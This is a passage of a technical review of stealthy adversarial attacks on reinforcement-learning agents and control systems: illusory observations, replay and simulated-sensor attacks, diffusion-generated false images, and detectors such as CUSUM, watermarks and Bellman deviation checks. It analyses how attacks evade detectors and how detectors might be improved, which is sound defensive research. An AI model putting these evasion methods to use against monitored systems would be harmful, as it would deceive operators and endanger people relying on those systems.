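The attack on the two-state task works because the starting state is random. If a task always began in the same state and its dynamics had no randomness, each sequence of actions would lead to exactly one sequence of observations, so any false observation would produce a sequence that never occurs in normal operation. Franzmeyer and colleagues prove that some environments allow no perfect illusory attack. An environment that varies more in normal operation gives an attacker more false observations that could pass as normal.

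The test tasks have deterministic dynamics but random starting states, distributed symmetrically around a central point, which is enough to make a perfect attack possible. In CartPole, the attacker can replace the true starting state with its mirror image, so that a pole leaning slightly to the left appears to lean slightly to the right. The attacker then shows the agent what would have happened from the mirrored start, given the agent's actions. The agent keeps this imaginary pole balanced while the real one falls over. The imaginary episode has to begin in a different state because, with deterministic dynamics, it would otherwise be identical to the real one.

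Some attackers could do without a model of the dynamics. If the policy always takes the same actions after the same observations, an attacker can replay the observations from a complete normal episode, and the agent will repeat the recorded actions, producing a normal trajectory. Reusing one recording would look suspicious after a few episodes, but an attacker with a large stock of them could pick a new one each time. Outside reinforcement learning, Franzmeyer and colleagues mention similar attacks by intruders who feed pre-recorded footage to surveillance cameras and by Stuxnet, a computer worm that targeted industrial control systems.

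### Detection rates in four control tasks

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their attacks on CartPole, Pendulum (swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there), HalfCheetah and Hopper, running 200 episodes for each of five random seeds. Their detector compares each observation with the prediction of a learned dynamics model, and they set its threshold so that it flagged about 3% of normal episodes.

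The conventional attack in the table is the learned "optimal" attack of Zhang, Chen and colleagues. This attack and the illusory attack each had a perturbation budget of 0.2, relative to the largest normal observation, while the perfect illusory attack had no budget. Each cell gives the agent's average reward, followed by the share of episodes the detector flagged.

| Task | No attack | Conventional | Illusory | Perfect illusory |
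|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The detector flagged nearly every conventional attack. It flagged the perfect illusory attacks about as often as normal episodes, as the theory requires, and the other illusory attacks at most 3.7% of the time. With a budget of 0.05, it still flagged 76% to 100% of the conventional attacks, but at most 1.5% of the illusory ones.

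The zero for HalfCheetah is odd, since the detector flags 3.1% of normal episodes in that task. The attacked trajectories were apparently more predictable than real ones, a statistical difference that a defender could use over many episodes. A normal robot has only about a 4% chance of completing 100 episodes without a false alarm, so a long run without alarms would be mild evidence of an attack.

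### What stealth costs the attacker

The illusory attack did practically as much damage as the conventional one in CartPole, and between 66% and 71% as much in the other three tasks. An attacker could therefore bring the detection rate close to the false positive rate by giving up at most about a third of the damage.

The perfect attack lost more of its damage in Hopper, where it kept only 16%. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this is because the robot moves its foot in much the same way whatever it observes. But in Pendulum, the perfect attack did more damage than the other illusory attack, presumably because its perturbations were not limited by a budget.

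Franzmeyer and colleagues combine damage and stealth in one number by multiplying the damage by the share of episodes that escape detection. In their bar chart of these adjusted scores, the conventional attacks score close to zero and the illusory attack has the highest average. In the table above, the conventional attack on Hopper reduced the reward by 1,720 but escaped detection in only 4.4% of episodes, so its adjusted damage is roughly 76. The illusory attack reduced the reward by 1,219 and escaped in 98.4%, so its adjusted damage is roughly 1,200. The same calculation gives the illusory attack the higher adjusted damage in all four tasks at both budgets.

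However, the adjustment assumes that an alarm at any point in an episode undoes all the damage. In CartPole, the agent earns one point per step, so under the conventional attack the pole fell after about nine steps, or a fifth of a second. The adjusted score counts that fall as prevented even if the alarm came on the last step. An attacker who can do the damage quickly may therefore still prefer the conventional method, especially if they don't mind being discovered afterwards.

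### Robust training against illusory attacks

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tried defences that don't rely on detection. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to every observation, and ATLA trains the agent against a learned attacker. The researchers measured damage on a scale where 0% means the attack had no effect and 100% is the damage from the most harmful attacks they found.

With a budget of 0.05, the conventional attack scored 85% against an undefended agent, 50% with smoothing and 75% with ATLA. With a budget of 0.2, the scores were 87%, 72% and 79% respectively, though an earlier version of the paper gave 62% for smoothing. Smoothing was thus useful against small changes, but neither method helped much against large ones.

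The illusory attack was less damaging to begin with, but the defences hardly reduced the damage. In the earlier version's results for the larger budget, the attack scored 67% without a defence, 59% with smoothing and 65% with ATLA. It still scored 64% against agents that had trained against an illusory attacker.

Robust training is unlikely to work against a perfect illusory attack. The agent receives observations with exactly the usual distribution, so it behaves exactly as it does in normal operation. To resist the attack, it would have to treat ordinary observations as unreliable, which would probably make it worse at its ordinary task.

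### A study with human observers

Franzmeyer and colleagues recruited ten graduate students to see whether humans could do better than the detector. The participants first watched a video of each system without an attack. They then watched 18 short clips of Pendulum and 24 of CartPole, and judged whether each clip showed the same system as the introductory video. Nobody told them about adversarial attacks. The table shows how often they judged the system to be different.

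| Clip | Both tasks | Pendulum | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.2% | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Conventional attack | 81.4% | 96.3% | 66.7% |
| Illusory attack | 32.4% | 37.0% | 27.7% |

The participants also rejected 83.3% of clips with another conventional attack, which works only in CartPole. The difference from normal clips was statistically significant for both conventional attacks but not for the illusory attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that the participants couldn't tell illusory attacks from normal operation.

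The study is small for this conclusion. Each class had six clips per task, and the reported percentages fit nine participants better than ten. Nine people would have made 108 judgements of illusory clips and 108 of normal ones, which gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on the difference, even before accounting for each person having made many judgements. The data are therefore compatible with people rejecting illusory clips about 11 points more often than normal ones. The participants also rejected a third of the normal clips, so they were not very good judges of normality. The CartPole clips lasted only ten frames, and someone who works with a machine every day would have much more information to judge by.

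### Who had the better model?

The attacker in these experiments had the environment's exact dynamics, while the defender had to learn them with a very small network (two hidden layers of ten units each). When the dynamics are deterministic, any false observation that differs from the one they produce is impossible in normal operation, so the KL divergence is infinite and a detector with an exact model would catch it immediately. The illusory attacks in the table, apart from the perfect ones, went undetected because their inconsistencies were smaller than the errors of the defender's model. A better model might catch many of them.

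The experiments don't show what a given ε means in practice. Franzmeyer and colleagues explain that the divergence between trajectories is hard to estimate, so they used a simpler stand-in, the distance between each false observation and the one the dynamics predict from the previous false observation. The detector measures almost the same thing, so it is the detector these attacks are best suited to evade. They describe it as similar to a CUSUM, but it applies a threshold to each prediction error separately, so errors that stay slightly too high never add up.

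A complete test would also look for dependence over longer periods. Franzmeyer and colleagues' theoretical detection protocol includes a check for whether the next observation depends on anything before the current observation and action. This check would detect Nasvytis and colleagues' noise with two-step correlation, which a one-step test would miss. Detectors that use a window of observations, such as DEXTER, might therefore catch some of the learned illusory attacks, but the experiments didn't include any such detectors.

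The theory also assumes that episodes never end. In CartPole, an episode stops when the real pole falls, so under the perfect attack the agent observes an upright pole until the episode ends after about 30 steps instead of 500. An operator who looked at how episodes ended would discover the attack as soon as one did, but the pole would already have fallen.

More generally, the limit applies only to information that the attacker controls. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested this in CartPole by leaving some readings untouched, which they call *reality feedback*. After training under attack, agents used these readings to recover part of their performance, and true readings of the pole helped more than those of the cart. A detector could also check whether the other readings agree with the true ones, as in the comparison of camera images with a robot's own position sensors. The attacker would then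 have to keep the two consistent, which in many tasks would rule out the most harmful false readings.

The true reward could also help the victim detect an attack, but Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the victim can't use it. They argue that rewards often arrive late or reveal little about the current state. This assumption is reasonable for CartPole, where every step earns the same reward until the pole falls, but harder to justify for HalfCheetah, where the reward depends on forward speed. If the robot appears to run normally while its reward is negative, there is good reason to suspect an attack.

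All four tasks are simulations with at most 17 numbers in each observation. Camera images pose a different problem, because the attacker must produce a whole scene that stays consistent from one image to the next.

### Attacks on actions and the delay before an alarm

So far, the detector has classified one episode at a time. A system that runs continuously has no natural point for that decision, and its operator cares more about how long an attack can last before the detector raises an alarm. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) analyses this question for an attacker who changes the agent's actions before they reach the environment but leaves its observations accurate. The statistical problem is similar to that of an observation attack, because the agent sees states that don't quite follow from the actions it chose.

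They measure detectability by the *information rate* I, the average KL divergence per step between the distribution of the next state under attack and its distribution in normal operation. A detector that allows a mean time of T steps between false alarms then needs, for large T, about

delay ≈ ln(T) / I

steps to detect the attack. No detector can do better in the worst case, and a CUSUM achieves this delay if it knows both distributions. The score it adds up is the logarithm of how much more probable the latest transition is under attack than in normal operation. Under attack, this score averages I per step, and the sum has to climb to a threshold of roughly ln(T).

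With 10,000 steps between false alarms and an information rate of 0.01, the delay is 9.21/0.01, or about 920 steps. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer would increase the delay to only about 1,380 steps, whereas halving the information rate would double it. A real defender doesn't know the attack in advance and has to estimate its effects, which usually takes longer.

The formula is useful only while the delay is much shorter than the time between false alarms. At an information rate of 0.001, it gives a delay of 9,210 steps. If the system also raised a false alarm every 10,000 steps, an alarm would be very little evidence of an attack.

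Suppose that the next state follows a Gaussian distribution and the attack shifts its mean. The divergence is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations, so a rate of 0.01 corresponds to a shift of only 0.14 standard deviations at every step, which would be invisible in any single transition. Halving the shift cuts the rate to a quarter and makes the delay before the alarm four times as long. If the damage per step is proportional to the shift, the smaller shift does half as much damage per step but twice as much in total before the alarm, so an attacker with unlimited time might prefer it. If the damage grows with the square of the shift, the total is the same for both.

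Russo and Proutiere show how to compute the least detectable attack for any chosen level of damage. They use an upper bound on the information rate, which is easier to work with than the rate itself. Repeating the calculation for different levels of damage gives a curve of detectability against damage, which the tests of SO-INRD lacked. A designer could also use this curve to choose between policies. However, the calculation requires a complete model of the environment, and they carried it out only for small problems.

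One example is a warehouse that can hold 35 items and sells an average of six a day. The agent decides how many to order, and the attacker changes the order. Limiting the size of the change doesn't necessarily make the attack hard to detect. If the warehouse has 5 items and the agent orders 10, it can't have more than 15 the next day. An attacker who increases the order to 13 therefore risks producing an impossible stock level if demand is low, whereas reducing it to 7 produces a result that looks like a day of high demand.

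Russo and Proutiere compared two attacks adjusted to do similar damage. One limited only the size of the change, while the other limited the information rate and chose its changes at random. The randomised attack took roughly three times as long to detect, averaged over 100 simulations, so the attacker gave up almost no damage to be stealthier. An attack that always made the same change in the same situation was less flexible. Its information rate was either about 0.56 or zero, depending on how heavily they penalised detectability.

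In systems with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, where the attacker tries to push the state far from zero, random attacks again achieved a better balance of damage and stealth than deterministic ones. As the attacker put more weight on damage, the information rate rose until the system approached instability. Beyond that point no stealthy attack exists, because an unstable system is easy to notice.

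In their main analysis, the agent calculates its reward from the state and the action it intended, so the reward can't reveal that an attacker changed the action. If the environment instead supplies the reward for the action actually carried out, the information rate gains a second term, the divergence between the reward distributions with and without the attack. This term is never negative, so it can only make the attacker easier to detect. If the rewards have no randomness, a single unexpected reward is enough to detect the attack.

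## Realistic false images in vision-based agents

Franzmeyer and colleagues' illusory attacks changed observations that contained at most 17 numbers. An agent that acts on camera images observes thousands of pixels, and researchers who attack such agents usually limit how far each pixel may change. This limit makes it almost impossible to change what the image shows.

Suppose the ball in Pong is 150 grey levels brighter than the background, and the attacker may change each pixel by up to 15 levels. Dimming the ball and brightening the background as much as possible still leaves a difference of 120 levels, so the ball remains clearly visible in the same place, surrounded by some noise. The attack works only because the policy's network reacts to this noise, so a defence that removes the noise stops the attack.

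### Defences that clean the image

Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, call an image *valid* if the game can reach the state it shows. Noise spread over the pixels almost always makes an image invalid, but a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images in small steps, can often turn it back into a valid one. Their defence, an agent called DP-DQN, uses such a model to produce several cleaned versions of each frame. It estimates each action's return in every version, then takes the action whose lowest estimate is highest.

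In Pong, with changes of up to 15 grey levels, DP-DQN scored between 18.2 and 21 under three attacks. An agent trained with the penalty of Zhang and colleagues, which keeps actions steady under small input changes, scored −20 or lower. Nearly all of the improvement came from cleaning the observations with the diffusion model. Under the strongest attack, an ordinary agent with the diffusion model scored 18.8, an agent that chose actions cautiously but lacked the diffusion model scored −21, and an agent with both scored 19.3.

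DMBP (diffusion model-based predictor) is a similar defence that uses recent observations and actions to clean each new observation. According to *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025), it withstood random noise and two kinds of adversarial attack. However, it requires the true initial state, and the operator has to set the number of cleaning steps by hand for each type and size of noise.

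DMBP can undo even large pixel changes. Blurring the frames cut an undefended Pong agent's score to −21, but an agent with DMBP scored 20. After extra training on rotated and shifted frames, it also scored 20 when the attacker rotated the image by three degrees, a change Korkmaz had used to defeat undefended agents. The ball and paddles keep their relative positions in all these images, so the cleaned frame still leads to the right action. DMBP would have no noise to remove if a clean-looking image showed the ball in the wrong place.

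### Realism, history and faithfulness

Sun and Zheng later broke their own defence with SHIFT, an attack of this kind that they and two colleagues presented in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*. Its images look real, fit the recent history and change something that matters for the agent's decision. In their main example, a car approaches a crosswalk with a pedestrian on it. The SHIFT-O variant shows the agent the same street without the pedestrian, while SHIFT-I shows an imaginary drive in which the car has already passed the crosswalk. In both cases the car keeps going and causes a collision.

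Sun, Liu and colleagues define these properties using the valid states. An image is *realistic* if it lies within a set distance of some valid state, and it *changes the meaning* if the nearest valid state differs from the true one. It is *aligned with the history* if the nearest valid state could follow from the last few observations with nonzero probability. A sequence of images is *faithful to the trajectory* if the distances between the observed and true images total no more than a set limit.

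Alignment with the history is a much weaker condition than Franzmeyer and colleagues' requirement that the whole trajectory be statistically normal. A transition that occurs once in 100 normal steps satisfies the definition because it is possible. Five in a row would occur by chance only about once in ten billion attempts if they were independent, and a detector that adds up evidence over time could notice them. The definition of changed meaning is also broad, because the nearest valid state might differ from the true one only in a detail that the agent ignores.

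Sun, Liu and colleagues argue that no known attack changes the meaning of an image while also fitting the history (alignment) and staying close to the true scene (faithfulness). Small pixel changes preserve alignment and faithfulness but don't change the meaning. SHIFT-O changes the meaning and stays close to the true scene, but the pedestrian vanishes from one frame to the next, which breaks alignment. SHIFT-I avoids such jumps, but its imaginary scene can be far from the real one.

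They call this a fundamental trilemma, but their evidence only compares existing attacks, and they leave open whether a better attack could satisfy all three conditions. The definitions don't rule out such an attack. Suppose the Pong ball covers four pixels of an 84 × 84 frame and is again 150 grey levels brighter than the background. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, moving the ball changes eight pixels and gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.7, while changing every pixel by 15 grey levels gives a distance of 4.9. By this measure, an image with the ball in the wrong place can therefore be closer to the true image than one with the ball in the right place and noise added.

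### Results against regularised and diffusion-based defences

The experiments covered four Atari games, the shooting game Doom and the driving simulator AirSim. The attacker knew the policy and the defences, and could observe the true state at every step. The table gives average scores over ten runs in which the attacker altered every frame, listing SHIFT-O before SHIFT-I. The regularised agent was trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty.

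| Environment | No attack, no defence | Regularised agent | DP-DQN | DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 / −20.8 | −20.6 / −21.0 | −14.0 / −20.6 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 19.4 / 19.4 | 21.8 / 10.6 | 22.0 / 19.2 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −375 / −337 | −116 / −303 | −185 / −302 |
| AirSim | 40.3 | 5.4 / 3.7 | 18.8 / 4.8 | 20.8 / 6.2 |

The 34.1 for Freeway comes from an undefended agent. DP-DQN scored 28.8 or 31.2 without an attack, depending on the version, so SHIFT-O lowered its score by somewhat less than it appears from the table. Its 21.8 under SHIFT-O is still poor. Sun and Zheng mention that an agent that always moves forward, whatever the traffic, scores about 21. SHIFT-O therefore removed nearly all the benefit DP-DQN got from observing the traffic, and under SHIFT-I DP-DQN scored lower than an agent that ignores its observations.

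SHIFT does not lower rewards by more than half in every setting. When SHIFT-O altered only a quarter of the frames, the agent with DMBP still scored 31.0 in Freeway and 65.4 in Doom. SHIFT-I remained effective when the attacker steered the agent at only a quarter of the steps, but it continued to show the imaginary scene between those steps, so the agent never observed the real one. In Freeway, the agent with DMBP scored 13.8 when steered at 15% of steps and 19.2 when steered at every step, so hiding the real road may have caused most of the harm.

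Each false image took about 0.2 seconds to produce. Sun, Liu and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but an Atari agent acts every 67 milliseconds, so the attack would need to be about three times as fast. Better hardware could probably achieve that.

### Defences that assume a perturbation budget

Sun and Zheng's other agent, BP-DQN, depends more directly on the perturbation budget. It keeps a set of possible true states, discards those that its earlier observations and actions rule out, and chooses the action whose worst outcome across the remaining states is best. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) found on three small tasks that most of the protection comes from choosing actions this way at run time, and little from the special training. They excluded SHIFT from their tests because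 it exceeds the budget.

An attacker who changes an observation by more than the assumed budget can make the agent rule out its true state. Suppose the agent knows that its position is between 4 and 6, the true position is 5, and the assumed budget is 1. If the agent observes 6.8, it concludes that its position is between 5.8 and 7.8. Combining the two ranges leaves only 5.8 to 6, which excludes the true position.

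An observation of 7.5 would leave no possible position. If the agent's model of the environment is right, an empty set of positions proves that the attacker has exceeded the budget. Venkatesh and colleagues' agent then acts on the observation, but it could raise an alarm instead. They logged the set during test episodes with trained agents, using 50 random seeds, and it was never empty, with or without attacks inside the budget. The alarm would therefore have produced no false positives in those episodes. However, it would miss the observation of 6.8.

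### How well does SHIFT hide?

Sun, Liu and colleagues measured stealth in Freeway, with DP-DQN as the target. The reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder trained on normal frames. The change between frames is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness has to move, and how far, to turn one frame into the next. Its values are multiplied by 1,000 here. The similarity to the true frame is 1 when the two frames are identical.

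| Attack | Score | Reconstruction error | Change between frames | Similarity to true frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack, 1 grey level | 30.0 | 3.45 | 0.81 | 0.997 |
| Gradient attack, 15 grey levels | 29.0 | 4.36 | 1.63 | 0.746 |
| Rotation by one degree | 27.2 | 6.41 | 0.80 | 0.824 |
| Shift by one pixel | 26.8 | 9.32 | 0.80 | 0.605 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 1.02 | 0.89 | 0.999 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 1.05 | 0.84 | 0.990 |

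The low reconstruction errors are weak evidence of stealth, because SHIFT uses the same autoencoder to make its images more realistic, which lowers those errors. A fairer test would use an autoencoder that the attacker could not access.

The comparison also has no row for unaltered frames. Frames altered by at most one grey level per pixel are almost identical to true frames, yet their error was 3.45. If true frames have similar errors, SHIFT's images are abnormally easy to reconstruct, and a detector that also flagged very low errors would catch them. Alternatively, this autoencoder may react strongly to faint noise, in which case true frames would have errors below 3.45.

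The change between frames is a poor test of whether an image fits the history. A frozen image would score zero, the best possible result, even though the traffic in Freeway never stops. SHIFT has no advantage here over the one-level gradient attack or the rotation.

Sun, Liu and colleagues also report results from three detectors that were not used to produce the images. Two of them monitor the change between frames. One raises an alarm when the change is far from its normal median for three steps in a row, and the other is a CUSUM. Neither detected SHIFT in Freeway, but this is weak evidence that SHIFT is hard to detect, because they also missed the rotation, the shift and two of the three pixel attacks limited to one grey level. They did detect every attack with a budget of 15. The paper reports only whether each attack was detected, and gives no false positive rate.

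The third detector, DIRE, recognises images made by diffusion models. It adds noise to an image, removes the noise with a diffusion model and measures the difference from the original, which is usually larger for real images. A classifier trained on these differences flagged 97.6% of ordinary generated frames in Pong and 95.5% in Freeway, but only 3% to 5% of SHIFT's frames. Sun, Liu and colleagues suspect that steering the images towards harmful actions makes them less typical of a diffusion model's output. The low detection rate is stronger evidence of stealth than the autoencoder's score, though the classifier had never trained on SHIFT's images. Training it on them might improve detection, at least until the attacker adapted.

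None of these detectors predicts the next frame, which would be a more natural way to detect a vanished pedestrian. Lin and colleagues' visual foresight method would probably predict a frame with the pedestrian still there. The policy would brake when given the predicted frame and drive on when given the observed one, and the difference in actions would trigger an alarm. Sun, Liu and colleagues accept that a sufficiently capable detector could find such inconsistencies in SHIFT-O.

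SHIFT-I is harder to detect this way because the earlier frames are false too, but its images may show the result of an action that the agent did not take. A model that uses the latest action in its prediction, as PEDM does, might detect the mismatch. The attack also considers only the last four steps, so a detector with a longer memory might find contradictions that don't appear within those steps.

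### Detection rates for a temporal attack

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* reports detection rates for its own attack, which also uses the history but isn't designed to create a realistic scene. He, Yu and colleagues tested it against two detectors from image classification. EPS-AD measures how far an image's statistics are from those of natural images, and Layer Regression relies on attacks disturbing some layers of a network more than others. The table shows the share of 1,000 attacked frames per attack that each detector flagged.

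| Detector | Attack | Pong | Seaquest | Qbert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPS-AD | FGSM | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| EPS-AD | Temporal | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Layer Regression | FGSM | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Layer Regression | Temporal | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The detectors flagged the temporal attack about half as often as FGSM, although the attacker had not designed it to evade them. In Pong, however, both detectors flagged another attack, based on a generative network, slightly less often than the temporal attack.

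The paper gives no false positive rates, so the figures don't show how useful the detectors would be. A detector that flagged 45% of all frames at random would match EPS-AD's result in Pong.

He and colleagues also tested MimicDiffusion, a diffusion-based cleaner. With this defence, a DQN agent in Pong scored 19.5 without an attack and 18.7 under FGSM, but only 5.4 under the temporal attack. Cleaning can therefore fail even when the perturbations have to be small. The limit was a Euclidean distance of 1.5, which allows large changes to a few pixels. By the earlier calculation, that is nearly enough to move the ball, so the attack may sometimes have changed the meaning of the image as well.

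### What one true observation can reveal

Sun, Liu and colleagues concede that a single true observation before the attack succeeds is enough to expose SHIFT-I. If the agent believes it has passed the crosswalk, one genuine frame would show the crosswalk still ahead. But SHIFT-I replaces every frame, so the true observation has to come from a source the attacker doesn't control.

Many robots already have such a source. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), which studies attacks on a robot's training data, describes a mobile robot that has a camera and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. The attacker can alter the camera images but not the LiDAR readings. Giving the policy both inputs may not be enough, because it could learn to rely mostly on the camera. The system should also check the two sources against each other, as in the defence that compares camera images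 with a robot's own position sensors.

Suppose a car estimates its position along the road from camera images and, separately, from the rotation of its wheels, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.7 metres. An alarm set at a difference of 2.1 metres would then flag about 0.3% of normal comparisons. Images of an imaginary drive that put the car 10 metres too far ahead would trigger the alarm almost every time. An attacker who knew about the check could still falsify the position by about a metre. The second sensor therefore limits the position error an attacker can cause, which is more relevant to safety than a limit on changes in pixel brightness.

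The trusted sensor also has to measure whatever the attacker changes. Wheel readings can be used to detect SHIFT-I's imaginary drive, but they match SHIFT-O's picture of the same street without the pedestrian. LiDAR could detect the pedestrian. The comparison must be frequent, because a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres in a second. If the pedestrian is 10 metres away, a check once a second may come too late.

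## Comparing rewards with learned values: a detection guarantee and its condition

A trained agent has learned roughly how much reward to expect from each action, so it can check its observations against its rewards. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use this check in a detector called Bellman Deviation Detection. They prove that it eventually detects an attack without raising false alarms, provided that the agent's learned values are accurate enough compared with the attacker's knowledge of the system.

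Their attacker is the "man in the middle" of control engineering, who sits between a controller and the physical system it runs (the *plant*). The attacker sends the controller false sensor readings and also replaces the controller's commands to the plant, whereas an observation attack changes only the readings. The detector's problem is much the same in both cases because it receives only the false observations.

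### Replays, simulated plants and watermarks

In a *replay attack*, the attacker records normal sensor readings and plays them back while damaging the plant. Replaying the readings requires no knowledge of how the plant works. Stuxnet used a replay attack at a uranium enrichment facility in Iran. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) reports that Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of readings before each attack and repeated them in a loop while the centrifuges spun fast enough to tear themselves apart.

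A *statistical-duplicate attack* requires complete knowledge. The attacker simulates the plant, adds random noise of the right size, and sends the simulated readings to the controller. These readings respond correctly to the controller's commands and have exactly the same distribution as normal readings, so they are as hard to detect as a perfect illusory attack.

Control engineers can detect both attacks with a *watermark*, a small random signal that the controller adds to its commands and keeps secret. The real plant responds to the watermark, but a recording or a simulation that lacks the watermark does not. Suppose the plant's own noise has a variance of 1, and the watermark adds 0.25 to the variance of each reading. The controller predicts each reading twice, once with the watermark and once without it. If the readings are genuine, the prediction errors have a variance of 1 with the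 watermark and 1.25 without it. If the readings come from a simulation with noise of variance 1, these variances are swapped. The attacker can reduce the variance of the simulated noise to 0.75 to correct the error variance with the watermark, but the variance without it then falls to 0.75, and no level of noise makes both correct.

Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that a dishonest sensor in a linear system can pass both tests in the long run only if its distortion has zero average power. A short burst of distortion also has zero average power over infinite time, so the theorem doesn't rule out quick damage.

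Watermarks make control less precise. *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* (Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues) tested replay attacks on four simulated water tanks, using a watermark that raised the control cost by 30%. Most watermarks also have a fixed strength and assume linear dynamics. *DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2025) trained a reinforcement learning agent to keep the watermark weak in normal operation and strengthen it when the detector's output indicates that an attack is more likely. On an emulated machine-tool controller and a physical stepper motor, this method detected replays faster than the watermarking schemes it was compared with.

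### An attacker who learns the plant

A watermark is useless against an attacker who can read the commands, because the attacker can feed the watermarked commands into the simulation. *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who reads every command and sensor value but has to learn the plant's dynamics by eavesdropping.

In their simplest plant, the next state is the current state multiplied by a number a, plus the command and some noise. The attacker estimates a and uses the estimate to simulate the plant. If a is 1 and the estimate is 1.1, each false reading contains an extra error of 0.1 times the previous reading. If the false readings have a mean square of 4, this error raises the variance of the controller's prediction errors by 0.1² × 4 = 0.04. The attack is therefore detectable only to the extent that the attacker's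 estimate is wrong.

In simulations, an attacker who eavesdropped for eight steps evaded detection more often than one who replayed a 20-step recording. The controller can slow the attacker's learning by adding a suitable random signal to its commands, but strong noise can speed it up, because larger movements can reveal more about the plant's dynamics.

Khojasteh and colleagues assume that the controller knows a exactly. A model-free reinforcement learning agent has no such model to test the readings against, so Rani and Franceschetti use the agent's learned values instead.

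### How Bellman Deviation Detection works

The agent has a finite number of states and actions. For each state s and action a, it has learned a value Q̂(s, a), which estimates the return from taking a in s and the best actions afterwards. V̂(s) is the highest of these values in state s. The true values satisfy the *Bellman equation*, in which Q(s, a) equals the average of r + γV(s′), where r is the reward and s′ is the next state.

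The attacker eavesdrops first, counting how often each state follows each state and action. These counts give the transition probabilities for a copy of the environment, which then generates the false observations. At each step the agent computes the deviation

d = Q̂(s, a) − r − γV̂(s′)

and keeps a separate average for each pair of state and action. It ignores pairs that it has visited too rarely for the average to settle. If the largest remaining average, positive or negative, is further than (1 + γ)ε from zero, the agent declares a breach. Here ε is an upper bound on the error in the agent's learned values. Without an attack, the error in Q̂ contributes at most ε to the average and the error in V̂ at most γε, so no average stays beyond the bound in the long run.

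Suppose an action leads either to state A, for which r + γV(s′) is 5, or to state B, for which it is 3. The true probability of A is 0.6, so the action's true value is 4.2. The attacker has estimated this probability as 0.4, so the false observations give an average of 3.8. The difference of 0.4 is the *value drift*. If the agent has learned a value of 4.15 for the action and exact values for A and B, the average deviation is −0.05 in normal operation and 0.35 under attack. With γ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, the alarm bound is 0.14, so only the attack triggers the alarm.

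The detector can miss large errors in the attacker's copy if they don't change the average value. Suppose an action leads to one of three states with values of 5, 4 and 3, and probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If the copy never produces the middle state and produces the other two equally often, the average is still 4, so this detector can't pick up the error. A dynamics model could reveal it, because the most common outcome is missing.

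The detector checks only one average for each state-action pair, so an attacker who knew the agent's learned values and the reward function could adjust the copy's probabilities until every average deviation was zero. Rani and Franceschetti's attacker instead makes the copy as accurate as the eavesdropped data allow.

### The condition for the guarantee

The guarantee holds if the smallest value drift over all state-action pairs is greater than 2(1 + γ)ε. Rani and Franceschetti call this the *information advantage condition*. With γ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, the agent's own errors can hide up to 0.14 of the drift, and the rest must exceed the alarm bound of 0.14, so the drift must be greater than 0.28.

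If the attack is active only half the time, the normal steps halve its effect on the averages, so the drift must exceed 0.56. If it is active 5% of the time, the drift must exceed 5.6, which is more than the largest reward in the simulation. The guarantee is therefore of little use against an attacker who acts rarely but at the right moments.

The proof uses the long-run share of time under attack, which is zero for any attack that ends. It also allows the attack to start at any time after monitoring begins, because a finite delay doesn't change the long-run average. In practice, a late start can make detection much slower. If a pair's average is zero after 10,000 normal visits, an attack with a drift of 1 needs more than 1,600 further visits to push the average past 0.14. Restarting the averages regularly, or using a CUSUM, would detect the attack sooner.

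An earlier version of the detector, in *Detection of Man-in-the-Middle Attacks in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2023), was harder to calibrate because its alarm bound depended on the error in the attacker's model, which the defender would have had to estimate without seeing the model. The new bound depends only on γ and the agent's own error. The agent may overestimate this error, which makes the detector less sensitive, but must not underestimate it.

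### Is the condition necessary?

Rani and Franceschetti describe the condition as necessary and sufficient. Their proof shows that it is sufficient, because when it holds, every average exceeds the alarm bound under attack and no average exceeds it otherwise. For necessity, they argue that the ranges of averages with and without an attack overlap when the condition fails. The overlap removes the guarantee, but an attack may still be detected.

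The detector can still catch an attack when the condition fails, because it uses the largest average, whereas the condition uses the smallest drift. Suppose the drift is 0.05 for one pair and 2 for another. The 0.05 makes the condition fail, but the other pair's average is at least 1.86 under attack, far above the bound of 0.14. The agent will raise the alarm as long as it visits that pair often enough.

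The condition is necessary only for a guarantee that covers every policy and every possible pattern of errors in the agent's values. If an agent visits only pairs with a small drift, and the errors in its values cancel as much of that drift as possible, a drift of 0.28 or less could go unnoticed.

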